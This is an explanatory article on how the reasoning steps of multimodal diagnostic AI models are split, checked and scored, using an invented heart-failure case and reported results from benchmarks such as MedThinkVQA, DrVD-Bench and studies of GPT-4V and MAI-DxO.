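# Scoring the Reasoning Steps of Multimodal Diagnostic AI, and What the Scores Mean for Clinical Safety

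## What a diagnostic reasoning trace is and why its steps are checked

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model trained on images and text together, so that an X-ray and a sentence describing it end up with matching internal representations. In medicine, the image may be a chest X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of a rash, and the text may be a short question or many pages of a patient's record.

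Many of these models now write out some reasoning between receiving a case and giving a diagnosis. This text is called a *reasoning trace*. Developers can get a trace by instructing the model to work through intermediate steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), or by training it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the reasoning and the final answer. The separation matters in practice because a grader can mark only the answer or go through the reasoning line by line.

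A *step* is a part of a trace that receives its own verdict, such as a sentence or a single claim. The *checker*, which gives the verdict, can be a doctor, a computer program or another AI model.

### The running case (invented)

In this invented example, a patient comes to hospital short of breath. A vision-language model receives a frontal chest X-ray and the patient's record, writes the six steps below, and answers "heart failure".

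- S1: The heart is enlarged, with a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.58.
- S2: The right costophrenic angle is blunted.
- S3: There is no consolidation.
- S4: BNP is 900 pg/mL on this admission.
- S5: These findings point to heart failure.
- S6: Pneumonia is unlikely without consolidation.

The answer is correct. In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, so fluid often backs up into the lungs.

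The cardiothoracic ratio in S1 is the greatest width of the heart on the X-ray divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. In adults, radiologists usually treat a ratio above 0.5 on a standard frontal film as a sign of an enlarged heart. The costophrenic angle in S2 is the sharp corner at the lower outer edge of each lung, where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Fluid around the lung fills that corner and makes it look rounded on the X-ray, which radiologists call blunting. Consolidation (S3) means that fluid, pus or cells have replaced the air in part of a lung. It appears as a white patch and is the classic X-ray sign of pneumonia, an infection of the lung.

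BNP, in S4, stands for B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone that the heart muscle releases when it is under strain. Laboratories measure its blood level in picograms per millilitre. In a breathless patient, a value under 100 makes heart failure unlikely, and 900 is high.

S4 is also false. The model presents a BNP of 900 pg/mL as a new result, but the record shows it is from two years earlier. The model still reaches the right diagnosis.

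### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call the two kinds of grading outcome-based and process-based evaluation. Outcome-based evaluation compares only the final answer with the known right one, so the invented trace gets full marks despite its stale blood test.

Some of the most prominent results in medical AI come from outcome-based grading. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI looks at all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, whereas MAI-DxO decides what to ask, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

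In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier account of the same system, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the test by turning 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. Each encounter opens with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate "gatekeeper" model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. Inside MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks tests, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the panel's consistency.

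MAI-DxO produces a great deal of reasoning, but its accuracy score depends only on the final diagnosis. A judge model compares that diagnosis with the published one and rates the match on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, and a 4 means that the core disease is right, some detail is missing, and treatment would stay largely the same. The only other measure is the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

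This way of marking diagnoses seems sound. Nori and colleagues had physicians independently grade 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 human ones, then measured their agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the human ones. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the judge was too strict.

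EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO named the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases and in 80% of a separate set from an emergency department. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians scored 36% on the complex cases with textbooks and internet search, 22% without them, and 47% on the emergency cases. These physicians were generalists, and 박 relays TechCrunch's objection that hospitals send cases this hard to specialists or teams. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to real patients.

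The accuracy score does not measure whether the panel's remarks were true. If one of the five simulated doctors misquoted a blood test in round three and the final diagnosis was unaffected, the score would be the same. That would matter little if correct diagnoses reliably came with sound reasoning.

### Right answers with flawed reasons

In the best-known test of whether correct answers come with correct reasoning, they did not always do so. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, gave GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz in which readers look at a medical picture and pick one of five answers. They prompted the model to write three labelled sections: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge,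 and step-by-step reasoning to an answer. Nine physicians, each covering one area of medicine, then marked every section as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's own explanation for reference.

GPT-4V picked the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% without reference materials, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 95.2% with them.

Physicians found a flaw in at least one section of GPT-4V's explanation for 35.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, or about 60 of 169. Flaws were most common in the image description, which was flawed for 27.2% of the correctly answered questions, compared with 12.4% for the reasoning and 8.9% for the recalled knowledge. In one case, the model correctly identified malignant syphilis and cited several pieces of evidence for it, but failed to recognise that two skin lesions shown from different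 angles came from the same disease. In another, it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar-looking eye condition.

The 35.5% figure may be unreliable because only one physician marked each question in the main analysis. When Jin and colleagues had additional physicians mark the 34 internal medicine cases, agreement (kappa) was 0.698 for the reasoning sections but lowest, at 0.470, for the image descriptions, where physicians had found the most flaws. Across the specialties, physicians who did better on the quiz themselves also tended to find more hidden flaws (a rank correlation of about 0.92), which suggests that weaker checkers missed some.

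GPT-4V is an old model. Jin and colleagues collected its answers in October 2023 and March 2024, so 35.5% is not an estimate of the rate for a system of late 2026. But the study does show that a model can match physicians' accuracy while using faulty reasoning in about a third of its correct answers, and that a grader who sees only the answers can't detect this.

### From mathematics to medicine

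Researchers had already met this problem in mathematics. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school-level word problems and compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on each step. The two methods produced about equally many right answers, but with feedback on each step, fewer of those answers came from bad reasoning. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label the steps of model-written solutions to harder problems, and used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a trace. Developers use such models to grade other models, choose among candidate solutions, or supply the reward in training.

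Human labels are expensive, so others have labeled steps automatically. A common method is to give a model the solution up to a given step, have it finish the solution eight times, and label the step correct if any of the eight attempts reaches the right final answer.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one process reward model on 860,000 examples labelled with this automatic shortcut and another on about 264,000 labelled by humans. They first used each model to pick the best of eight solutions, counting only the final answer. The model with automatic labels did slightly better, averaging 65.9% against 64.9% over seven mathematics tests, though taking the most common of the eight answers, with no reward model, gave 66.2%. The model with human labels was much better at finding the first wrong step in a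 solution, scoring 56.5 against 40.1 on a scale that combines catching faulty solutions with passing sound ones.

They explain that the shortcut measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is right. The invented case shows the difference. If a model continues from S4 eight times, it will very likely conclude "heart failure" at least once. That is the right answer, so the shortcut labels S4 correct.

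Step scoring moved into medicine in 2025 with the first medical process reward models and systems such as ChestX-Reasoner, a chest X-ray model trained with step-by-step supervision drawn from radiologists' reports. Steps are harder to check in medicine than in mathematics or programming. Yang and colleagues point out that a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution and test code by running it, but that in domains without such tests, AI judges' scores remain stand-ins for what people want to know. A diagnosis can be compared with a reference answer, but its steps often can't, and checking one may take the image, the record, a textbook, or all three.

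### Four questions about a step

Asking whether a reasoning step is right is too coarse for medicine because it combines four separate questions: whether someone can check the step, whether it is true, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether it led the model to its answer.

A step can be checked if there is evidence that could settle whether it is true. A checker can test S1 by measuring the X-ray with a ruler, and S4 by looking up the laboratory results in the record. A sentence like "the overall picture is worrying" gives a checker no specific claim to test. *Step-level verifiability* is the extent to which a checker can check each step in a trace against evidence. It depends on *grounding*, the link between a statement and the part of the image or record that supports it. A highly verifiable step can still be wrong. S4 is false, even though it gives a named test, a number, a unit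 and a date, which make it about as checkable as a medical statement gets.

The error is also easy to miss because only the date reveals it. A checker that searches the record for "900" will find the number and may pass the step.

If the model had got the date right and written "BNP was 900 pg/mL two years ago", the step would be true but would be much weaker evidence about why the patient is breathless today. Similarly, S3 may be accurate, but early pneumonia does not always show on an X-ray, so a clean film lowers the chance of pneumonia by less than a reader might take S6 to mean. To judge how well a true step supports a conclusion, a checker needs medical knowledge as well as access to the file.

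The last question is *faithfulness*, or whether the stated steps led the model to its answer. All six steps could be true and relevant, and the model could still have reached "heart failure" another way, for instance from an old diagnosis mentioned in the record. There is some reason to worry about this for image steps in particular. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* cites work by Huppertz and colleagues in which GPT-4V's diagnostic accuracy was 8.3% from images alone and 29.1% once the prompt supplied context, with frequent fabricated findings. A model that gets most of its accuracy from the text can still describe the image fluently. This doesn't show that any particular image step had no influence on the diagnosis. To test a step's influence, someone has to change the input, for example by editing the BNP value in the record, and see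 whether the diagnosis changes, because a closer reading of the trace can't show this.

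## Splitting a trace into steps and sorting them by evidence

Someone has to divide a trace into steps before a checker can judge them. In the invented trace, each of the six sentences is one step. A grader could reasonably divide the same text into more or fewer steps, and the score would change.

### Choosing the unit

Sentences are the easiest unit to use. A simple program can find them, and they keep the model's wording, so a doctor can see which words got which verdict. But one sentence can contain several claims. S4 contains three: that the patient has a BNP result, that the value is 900 pg/mL, and that it comes from this admission. Only the last is false, but if the whole sentence is marked "wrong", the doctor can't see which claim is the false one.

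Splitting the text into single claims solves this, because checking each claim requires looking up only one thing. But splitting requires rewriting the sentences, usually with another language model, and this can change their meaning. If a trace says "probably no consolidation" and the splitter drops "probably", the checker will judge a stronger claim than the model made. Graders can catch such changes by comparing each claim with its original sentence to see if anything was added or lost.

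*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach in MedThinkVQA, a benchmark made from radiology cases. GPT-5-mini splits each explanation under a set of rules: add no facts, put one observation or inference in each step, keep each step under about 30 words, and separate contrasts such as "X, not Y". It also receives the case's title, history and expert-written imaging findings, to help it work out what the words refer to. This is a little risky. One case is titled "Ureteropelvic junction laceration following blunt trauma", which is also the correct diagnosis, so GPT-5-mini could reword a vague statement to be closer to the right answer, despite the rule against adding facts.

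A third option is to extract findings. A program reduces the text to entries such as "consolidation: absent", which it can compare with entries from a radiologist's report even when the two are worded differently. This works well for large collections, but it discards the reasoning. A list of image findings from the invented trace would have three entries, all correct, but would leave out the stale blood test.

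Researchers can also fix the stages in advance, for example by asking every model to describe the image, then the record, then its conclusion. Every trace then has the same number of steps, and it's easy to compare models at a given stage. But the stages may not match how a model (or a doctor) would have approached the case.

### How the unit changes the score

The invented trace has one wrong unit however a grader divides it, but the percentage correct varies a lot.

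| Unit | How the trace divides | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | S1 to S6 | 1 of 6 | 83% |
| Single claim | S1 in two, S4 in three, the rest unchanged | 1 of 9 | 89% |
| Fixed stage | Image (S1–S3), record (S4), conclusion (S5–S6) | 1 of 3 | 67% |

A hospital that compared one product's 89% with another's 67% might only be comparing two ways of cutting up text.

The way a real trace is split also changes its score. In one MedThinkVQA case, a 39-year-old woman had nipple discharge, and the correct diagnosis was abscesses in both breasts. GPT-5 chose papillomas, which are usually benign growths in the milk ducts, and explained its choice in five sentences. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-5 split this explanation, it produced eight steps, and a breast imaging expert marked three of them correct (38%). Four of the five original sentences contain at least one error, so scoring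 by sentence would give 20%.

Most of the difference comes from the last sentence, which argues for papilloma and against three other diagnoses. It counts as one wrong sentence when scored whole, but as two wrong steps and two correct ones when split. Finer splitting raises the score when a wrong sentence has true parts, and can lower it when one sentence contains several errors.

Even when steps are defined the same way, two models with similar percentages of correct steps can differ in how many wrong steps they produce per case, because one writes more steps. Yao and colleagues scored 100 sampled cases for each of two open models, MedGemma-27B and InternVL3.5-14B. About 62% of MedGemma's steps and 63% of InternVL's were correct. But MedGemma's explanations averaged 10.7 steps and InternVL's 6.1, so MedGemma produced about 4.1 wrong steps per case and InternVL about 2.2. It therefore makes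 sense to report the number of wrong steps per case next to the percentage.

### Workflows with fixed stages

Fan, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Step-CoT*, divide the reading of a chest X-ray into seven questions:

1. Detection: is any area abnormally light or dark?
2. Distribution: is the abnormality in one place or spread out?
3. Pattern: does it look like consolidation, a net of fine lines, or something else?
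4. Location: which part of the chest is it in?
5. Morphology: what are its edges and interior like?
6. Secondary effects: has it shifted or squeezed anything nearby?
7. Diagnosis: what do the findings add up to?

DeepSeek-R1, a language model, extracted answers to these questions from clinicians' original reports on 10,068 chest X-ray studies in three public collections. It entered "N/A" where a question did not apply, and a physician reviewed the resulting labels.

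Scoring by stage can reveal differences that a single accuracy figure would not. On 200 cases, Fan and colleagues compared a clinician with two models that they had trained on these questions, a larger "teacher" and a smaller "student". The teacher beat the clinician at all four stages they compared. The student beat the clinician at detection (80.4% against 72.1%), distribution and location, but did worse at diagnosis (68.5% against 73.1%). The comparison may favour the models, because the reference answers came from written reports and the models had trained on answers extracted in the same way, so they may have learned how those reports tend to describe things.

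All seven questions are about the X-ray, so S4 doesn't fit this scheme. The stages also depend on each other. A model that misses an abnormality at the first stage has nothing to locate or describe at the later ones, so one mistake can lose it several marks. More than half of the studies are normal, and a model that recognises a normal X-ray may get the remaining questions right with little further work.

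*DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels and covers CT, MRI, ultrasound, X-rays and pathology slides. Level 0 is image quality, Level 1 basic information such as the type of scan, Level 2 anatomy, Level 3 lesions (areas of abnormal tissue), and Level 4 diagnosis. Physicians wrote the questions, and the benchmark has 7,789 image-question pairs. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, none newer than April 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 86% on basic information, 66% on anatomy and 41% on lesions, but 48% on diagnosis.

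Twelve of the 19 models scored higher on diagnosis than on lesions, although guessing would give about the same score on both. Zhou and colleagues call this "overdiagnosis without understanding" and suggest that models learn to match whole images to diagnoses without finding the evidence.

This comparison calls for some caution because each image in that part of the benchmark came with a question at only one level, so the two averages come from different images. In another part, Zhou and colleagues asked questions at every level about the same 487 images, and all five models they report did better on lesions than on diagnosis. Their results with altered images are more worrying. On questions about CT scans from which they had digitally removed a lesion, o3 scored 19% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16%, both worse than guessing.

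Accuracy also depends on how the questions are presented. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55% of diagnoses right when it saw the questions for all levels at once, 48% when it saw them separately, and 35% when each question came with the model's earlier answers. Zhou and colleagues think that early mistakes carried over into later answers. By contrast, passing information between stages helped the teacher model that Fan and colleagues had trained to do this. Its diagnostic accuracy fell from 78.3% to 65.5% without the component that passed the information. A model can therefore score low at a late stage because it handles its earlier answers badly, even if it can do the stage itself.

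Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has no clinical notes and that real diagnosis doesn't always follow a fixed order. For example, a doctor who sees a high BNP may look at the X-ray again.

### Image, record and inference steps

Whatever the unit, the checker has to know where to look for evidence, and it helps to sort the steps on that basis.

An *image step* states what an image shows, as S1, S2 and S3 do. The checker needs the image that the model received, and sometimes a measurement or a marked region. If the step describes a change, such as "the heart has grown", the checker also needs the earlier image.

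A *record step* states what the patient's record contains. S4 is the only one in the invented trace. The checker needs the original entry with its date and unit, and must confirm that the entry belongs to the right patient. The checker also needs any later entries that change it. In the breast case, the history first recorded discharge from one breast, and GPT-5 relied on that. The patient later explained that the discharge came from both, and the expert marked the step wrong.

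An *inference step* draws a conclusion from earlier steps and medical knowledge, as S5 and S6 do. To check it, the checker needs those earlier steps and a source such as a clinical guideline.

Some steps need more than one kind of evidence. In the breast case, GPT-5 ruled out an abscess because there was "no pain, erythema, or inflammatory changes" (erythema is redness of the skin). The history recorded that the skin was not inflamed, but the MRI showed inflamed tissue, and a breast abscess can develop without obvious outward signs. The expert gave this step three error labels. If a checker has to open two sources to judge a step, the step probably needs splitting.

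Wording can also mislead whoever does the sorting. "The X-ray shows heart failure" sounds like an image step, but an X-ray shows an enlarged heart or fluid, and heart failure is a conclusion from those findings. A checker that only compares the sentence with the final diagnosis would pass it without checking the findings or the inference drawn from them.

### What MedThinkVQA found

MedThinkVQA combines fixed stages with finer splitting. Yao and colleagues took 8,067 cases from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's peer-reviewed collection of teaching cases, and kept 720 of them for testing. The cases have 6.62 images on average, compared with 3.24 for the highest average among the other benchmarks they list.

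A model receives the patient's history and images and chooses among five diagnoses. Yao and colleagues removed test cases whose history named the diagnosis and cases that four text-only models all got right. The history still helps somewhat, since GPT-5 scored 33% without any images, compared with 20% for guessing. It scored 47% with four fifths of the images.

The benchmark has three stages, and experts wrote reference text for each. The model describes each image, combines its findings into a summary of the case, and then weighs the possible diagnoses. Automatic measures compare the descriptions and summaries with the experts' versions. For the last stage, GPT-5 labels each step as correct or incorrect and as critical to the diagnosis or not. It also assigns wrong steps one or more of four error types: misread images, a misunderstood history, faulty reasoning, and false medical knowledge.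 The first two correspond to image and record steps, and the other two to inference steps. GPT-5 receives the experts' text but no images, so it judges an image step against a description of the image.

Two physicians reviewed 202 steps from 50 cases and found 44 (22%) wrong. They agreed closely, and the model checker's verdicts were similar to theirs. Of the 44 wrong steps, 77% involved misread images and 23% involved faulty reasoning.

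The 77% is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show that image steps fail more often than other steps. If most of the 202 steps described images, most of the errors would involve images even if the models failed equally often on every type of step. To compare failure rates, a grader would have to sort the 158 correct steps by type as well.

The mix of errors also varies between models. The checker found misread images in 64% of GPT-5's wrong steps and faulty reasoning in 39% (a step can have both). For InternVL3.5-14B, faulty reasoning was slightly more common than misread images (57% versus 51%).

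Right answers often came with some wrong steps, as in Jin and colleagues' study of GPT-4V. When GPT-5 chose the correct diagnosis, 15% of its steps were wrong, compared with 36% when it chose incorrectly. For critical steps, the figures were 4% and 25%.

The strongest evidence that image reading limits these models' accuracy comes from a 200-case experiment in which Yao and colleagues gave four models an expert's summary of the images along with the images. Accuracy rose by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points, reaching 1.9 to 2.6 times its original level. GPT-5, for example, went from about 46% to 88%. When the models first wrote their own image descriptions or summaries and then used them, the accuracy of all four fell by 3 to 12.5 points.

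Some of the improvement probably comes from expert summaries that nearly give away the diagnosis. These are published teaching cases with known diagnoses, and Yao and colleagues checked only the patient's history for giveaways, not the summaries. In the case with the revealing title, the expert's summary of the image describes urine leaking through a breach at the ureteropelvic junction, where the kidney meets the tube that drains it. The correct answer is a laceration at that junction, so the model has very little left to infer. This objection doesn't apply to the models' own summaries, which made their answers worse.

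Claude 4.6 Opus scored highest on the full test at 57.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 55.7% and GPT-5.2 at 54.9%. The best open model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 52.2%. Two clinicians who saw the same histories, images and options got 77% of 96 sampled cases right.

Companies have since released stronger models, but none seem to have public MedThinkVQA scores. The leaderboard, MedThinkVQA's *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (2026), opened in March 2026. According to MedThinkVQA's *Submission Guide*, the leaderboard uses the publicly released test cases, so newer models may have seen the questions during training.

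Results from a different benchmark suggest that this could matter. On the original MedXpertQA-MM, a public set of medical questions with images, the AI data company Mercor lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 79.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 83.5%. On Mercor's 200 held-out questions, they scored 64.7% and 62.7%, though the new questions may simply be harder. Newer models still misread images. In an electrocardiogram test that Mercor (2026) described in June, Gemini 3.5 Flash reported on every run signs of an acute heart attack that were not there, and it recommended emergency treatment.

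## Deciding what counts as a correct step

The checker needs a standard for passing or failing each step. S4 is easy to judge because its date for the BNP test contradicts the record. S5 and S6 are harder because two good doctors could disagree after looking at the same X-ray and record. One might accept "pneumonia is unlikely", while the other might want a repeat X-ray first.

### Why a step rarely has one right form

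Doctors can reach the same diagnosis by different routes. One might diagnose heart failure from an enlarged heart on the X-ray, another from swollen ankles and a past heart attack, and another from an ultrasound scan of the heart. Their steps would differ, but all could be correct. There can also be more than one correct treatment. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test set of medical reasoning with labelled errors, gives the example of early-stage cancer, for which guidelines support both surgery and focused radiation. It counts dismissing a valid alternative as an error.

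Medical evidence also tends to change the probability of a disease without settling whether the patient has it. An enlarged heart makes heart failure more likely, but some people with enlarged hearts don't have heart failure, and fluid around a lung can also come from infection or cancer. S1 to S4 can support S5 well, but they can't prove it the way one line of algebra proves the next.

Experts' written explanations may not show how they reached a diagnosis. *Clinical-R1* (2025), a paper on training medical language models, describes clinicians as relying on dual-process thinking, which combines fast recognition with slower, deliberate analysis. A radiologist who has read thousands of chest X-rays may recognise heart failure at a glance and work out the reasons while writing the report. Those reasons can be sound, but their order is the one the radiologist used to explain the diagnosis. A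 model that gives its steps in a different order did not necessarily reason worse than the radiologist.

The grader has to set a cutoff time for the evidence used to judge a step, and ignore everything that came later. Suppose the patient in the running case has a CT scan the next day, and it shows a small pneumonia hidden behind the heart. S6 may still have been reasonable when only the X-ray was available. Without a cutoff, a grader who knows about the CT scan will be tempted to fail S6, and may also pass a reckless guess that a later test happened to confirm.

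### Where reference reasoning comes from

Many graders compare a trace with *reference reasoning*, meaning steps written by experts or derived from reports or articles. The main sources have different weaknesses.

| Source | Cost | Likely bias | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | Low, since hospitals already have them | Towards whatever the referring doctor asked about | Most of the reasoning, and findings nobody thought worth mentioning |
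| Teaching cases and case reports | Low for the grader, since experts have already written them | Towards rare or instructive cases | False starts, and cases that nobody solved |
| Commissioned annotation | High, since physicians must write or check each step | Towards the habits of a few annotators | Valid routes the annotators didn't think of |
| Model-written rationales | Low per case | Towards the model's habits and the answer it was given | Doubt, and evidence against the answer |

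In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) checked how reliable findings taken from routine reports are. For their dataset, REVEAL-CXR, GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from chest X-ray reports, and a second model sorted them into 12 labels, such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions then compared the labels with the images, with three reviewing each X-ray. In 619 of 1,000 cases, a majority of the three did not fully accept the labels.

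This suggests that labels extracted from reports are a poor answer key until someone has compared them with the images, though it doesn't mean that 62% of the reports were wrong. The radiologists could choose "agree mostly", which Wei and colleagues later counted as disagreement because the radiologists had used it inconsistently. The radiologists also saw neither the original report nor the patient's full history, and the two models may have introduced mistakes.

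Teaching cases, such as the Eurorad cases in MedThinkVQA, contain much more reasoning. Yao and colleagues warn that such collections can carry geographic, demographic and practice-style biases, and that they cover rare conditions unevenly. They also removed some reasoning when they edited the cases. When a case had more than five possible diagnoses, they cut the list to five and had GPT-5-mini delete mentions of the others from the expert's discussion. If one of the deleted diagnoses appears in a trace, even for a good reason, there is nothing in the reference to compare it with.

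References drawn from journal articles can also reward the style of those articles. In *MedReaMM* (2026), a model extracts a reasoning path from a published article and its diagnosis, and a grader scores another model's path against it from 1 to 5. The top mark requires a comprehensive list of possible diagnoses and detailed reasoning about how the disease works. A journal article should contain both, but a doctor with a straightforward case would write much less.

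Commissioned annotation avoids some of these problems because the researchers decide what the experts write, but it is slow. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes MedThink-Bench, which has expert-written, step-by-step reasoning for 500 medical questions. It also describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 criteria for only five scenarios.

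### Reasoning written by models

Researchers can cut the cost by having a model write the reasoning and experts check it. For *MedThink* (2024), a model received an image, a question and the correct answer, and wrote a rationale connecting them. Physicians reviewed the rationales and sent inadequate ones back. If the model failed three times, they wrote the rationale themselves.

*OPENMEDREASON* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to about 196,000 examples built from figures in biomedical articles. A medical vision-language model drafts each rationale from the figure, the text about it, the question and the correct answer. GPT-5-mini removes unsupported claims and rewrites the rest in a fixed order: the type of image, what it shows, what that means clinically, and why the answer follows. GPT-5 then discards rationales that fail a final check.

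The article's text gives the models less room to invent things than they would have if asked to explain an answer from scratch. But they still work backwards from the answer, so their rationales are likely to read as though the evidence led smoothly to one conclusion, even where a doctor would have hesitated.

An internist reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and judged the reasoning faithful to the image's context in all of them. This is encouraging, but with only one reviewer we can't tell how often a second would have agreed. The true fault rate could also be as high as about 3%, even with no faults found in 100 cases.

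Training on references like these can also make a model sound more like them. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their dataset, then scored its reasoning on 1,500 held-out questions using checklists derived from the same kind of rationale. The trained model mentioned 89.2% of the medical-knowledge points on the checklists, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 80.7%. It also mentioned the most image findings, but described only 87.8% of them correctly, compared with 91.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

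They think the training taught the model which evidence matters. It may also have taught the model what these rationales usually mention, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. A second judge model ranked the systems in the same order, but it used the same checklists, so its ranking can't show which explanation is right either.

### Three standards of correctness

Suppose the reference for the running case is a radiologist's report that reads, "Enlarged heart. Small right pleural effusion. No consolidation." Whether a step counts as correct then depends on which standard the checker applies.

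| Step | Matches the reference | Follows strictly | Is clinically defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2: blunted angle | Pass, if the checker knows that fluid causes blunting | Not applicable to an observation | Pass |
| S4: BNP of 900 on this admission | No match, since the report has no blood tests | Not applicable to a reported fact | Fail, since the result is two years old |
| S5: findings point to heart failure | No match, since the report names no diagnosis | Fail, since other conditions can cause these findings | Arguable, since the X-ray supports it but the old BNP adds little |
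| S6: pneumonia is unlikely | No match | Fail, since early pneumonia may not show | Physicians may disagree |

Matching a model's steps against a reference is the easiest standard to automate. It can also reveal omissions, which a checker will miss if it only looks at what the model wrote. Jiang and colleagues report that models tested on the MedR-Bench benchmark wrote mostly accurate steps but left out critical ones. However, matching can reject a valid step that has no counterpart in the reference. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by also accepting steps that contribute to the right answer.

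Under the strict standard, a step passes only if it must be true whenever the earlier steps are true. This works for arithmetic, units and dates. For example, it takes no clinical judgement to see that a two-year-old BNP result is not from this admission. But hardly any useful diagnostic inferences would pass. A model could get a high score by writing only safe statements such as "heart failure is possible", which would not help anyone treat the patient.

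Under the clinical standard, a step is correct if a competent clinician could accept it given the evidence available at the time. This standard seems the best fit for inference steps because it allows for uncertainty and different routes to the answer. Reviewers sometimes apply it to the reasoning but hold the answer to a stricter test. For *MedCTA* (2026), a benchmark for medical AI agents that use tools, clinicians judged the final answer on correctness but the reference steps only on plausibility. The standard's weakness is that the verdict can depend on which clinician gives it.

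### A proposed rubric

A detailed scoring guide, or rubric, might make clinicians' verdicts more consistent. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) offers one, first published in September 2026 and revised in October. It covers seven areas, including factual accuracy, reasoning, timing, uncertainty and safety, with marks from 1 to 5. An inference counts as valid if it is "clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point", even if it doesn't strictly follow from it.

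The descriptions that define each mark are called anchors. For the validity of the reasoning they are, in shortened form:

1. A fundamental error or contradiction invalidates the conclusion or could lead to harm.
2. Several inferences lack support, and important conclusions don't follow well from the evidence.
3. Most of the reasoning is defensible, with one or two questionable inferences that don't change the main conclusion.
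4. The evidence supports every clinically important inference.
5. The response also makes the links to the evidence explicit and, where the task calls for it, explains why the evidence favours one interpretation without overstating the case.

The invented trace would probably get a 3. S5 relies partly on an old blood test and S6 is worded a little too confidently, but heart failure remains the best explanation. The mistake in S4 belongs mainly under factual accuracy or timing. Graders record each underlying mistake once, and lower a mark in another area only if the mistake had a separate effect there. Otherwise, one wrong date could look like several independent errors.

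The rubric requires the people who prepare a case to write down, before anyone sees a model's response, when the decision is made, what evidence is available by then, and which alternatives they would accept. Graders can then credit a different route if it covers the same required decisions, and they don't mark down a list of possible diagnoses just because the eventual diagnosis wasn't at the top. A grader who can't judge something records it as "indeterminate" instead of guessing. Graders flag safety-critical errors separately, and good marks elsewhere can't cancel the flag.

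Jiang and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether graders using this proposed scale agree, whether it measures what it should, or whether it is useful in practice. Its anchors describe a whole response, so a checker that judges each step could use the scale's definition of a valid inference but not its five marks.

Older scoring guides for human reasoning have had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues' review reports that agreement between graders using IDEA, a tool for scoring medical students' admission notes, ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A revised version reached 0.84 on notes by more senior trainees. Redesigning a guide may therefore improve agreement a great deal, though neither result comes from grading a model's output.

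### How far physicians agree

Agreement between physicians differs considerably from study to study, partly because researchers asked them different questions. The highest of the four figures here, a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, comes from the two physicians who reviewed 202 steps for MedThinkVQA. Yao and colleagues asked them whether each step was factually correct and, if not, what kind of error it contained.

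Zheng and colleagues had two physicians independently review each of 1,000 text-only cases in MedPRMBench. The physicians gave the same verdict on 84.7% of the 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. The reasoning contained planted errors, and both physicians saw the same suggested labels, which they could accept or correct. The shared suggestions probably raised agreement, since two physicians who accept the same label will agree even if neither looked closely at the step.

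In REVEAL-CXR, three radiologists reviewed each X-ray and voted on whether to accept the full set of suggested labels. Wei and colleagues measured the agreement between each radiologist's vote and the majority vote, and found a kappa of 0.62. Each radiologist's own vote counted towards the majority, so agreement between two independent radiologists would probably be lower.

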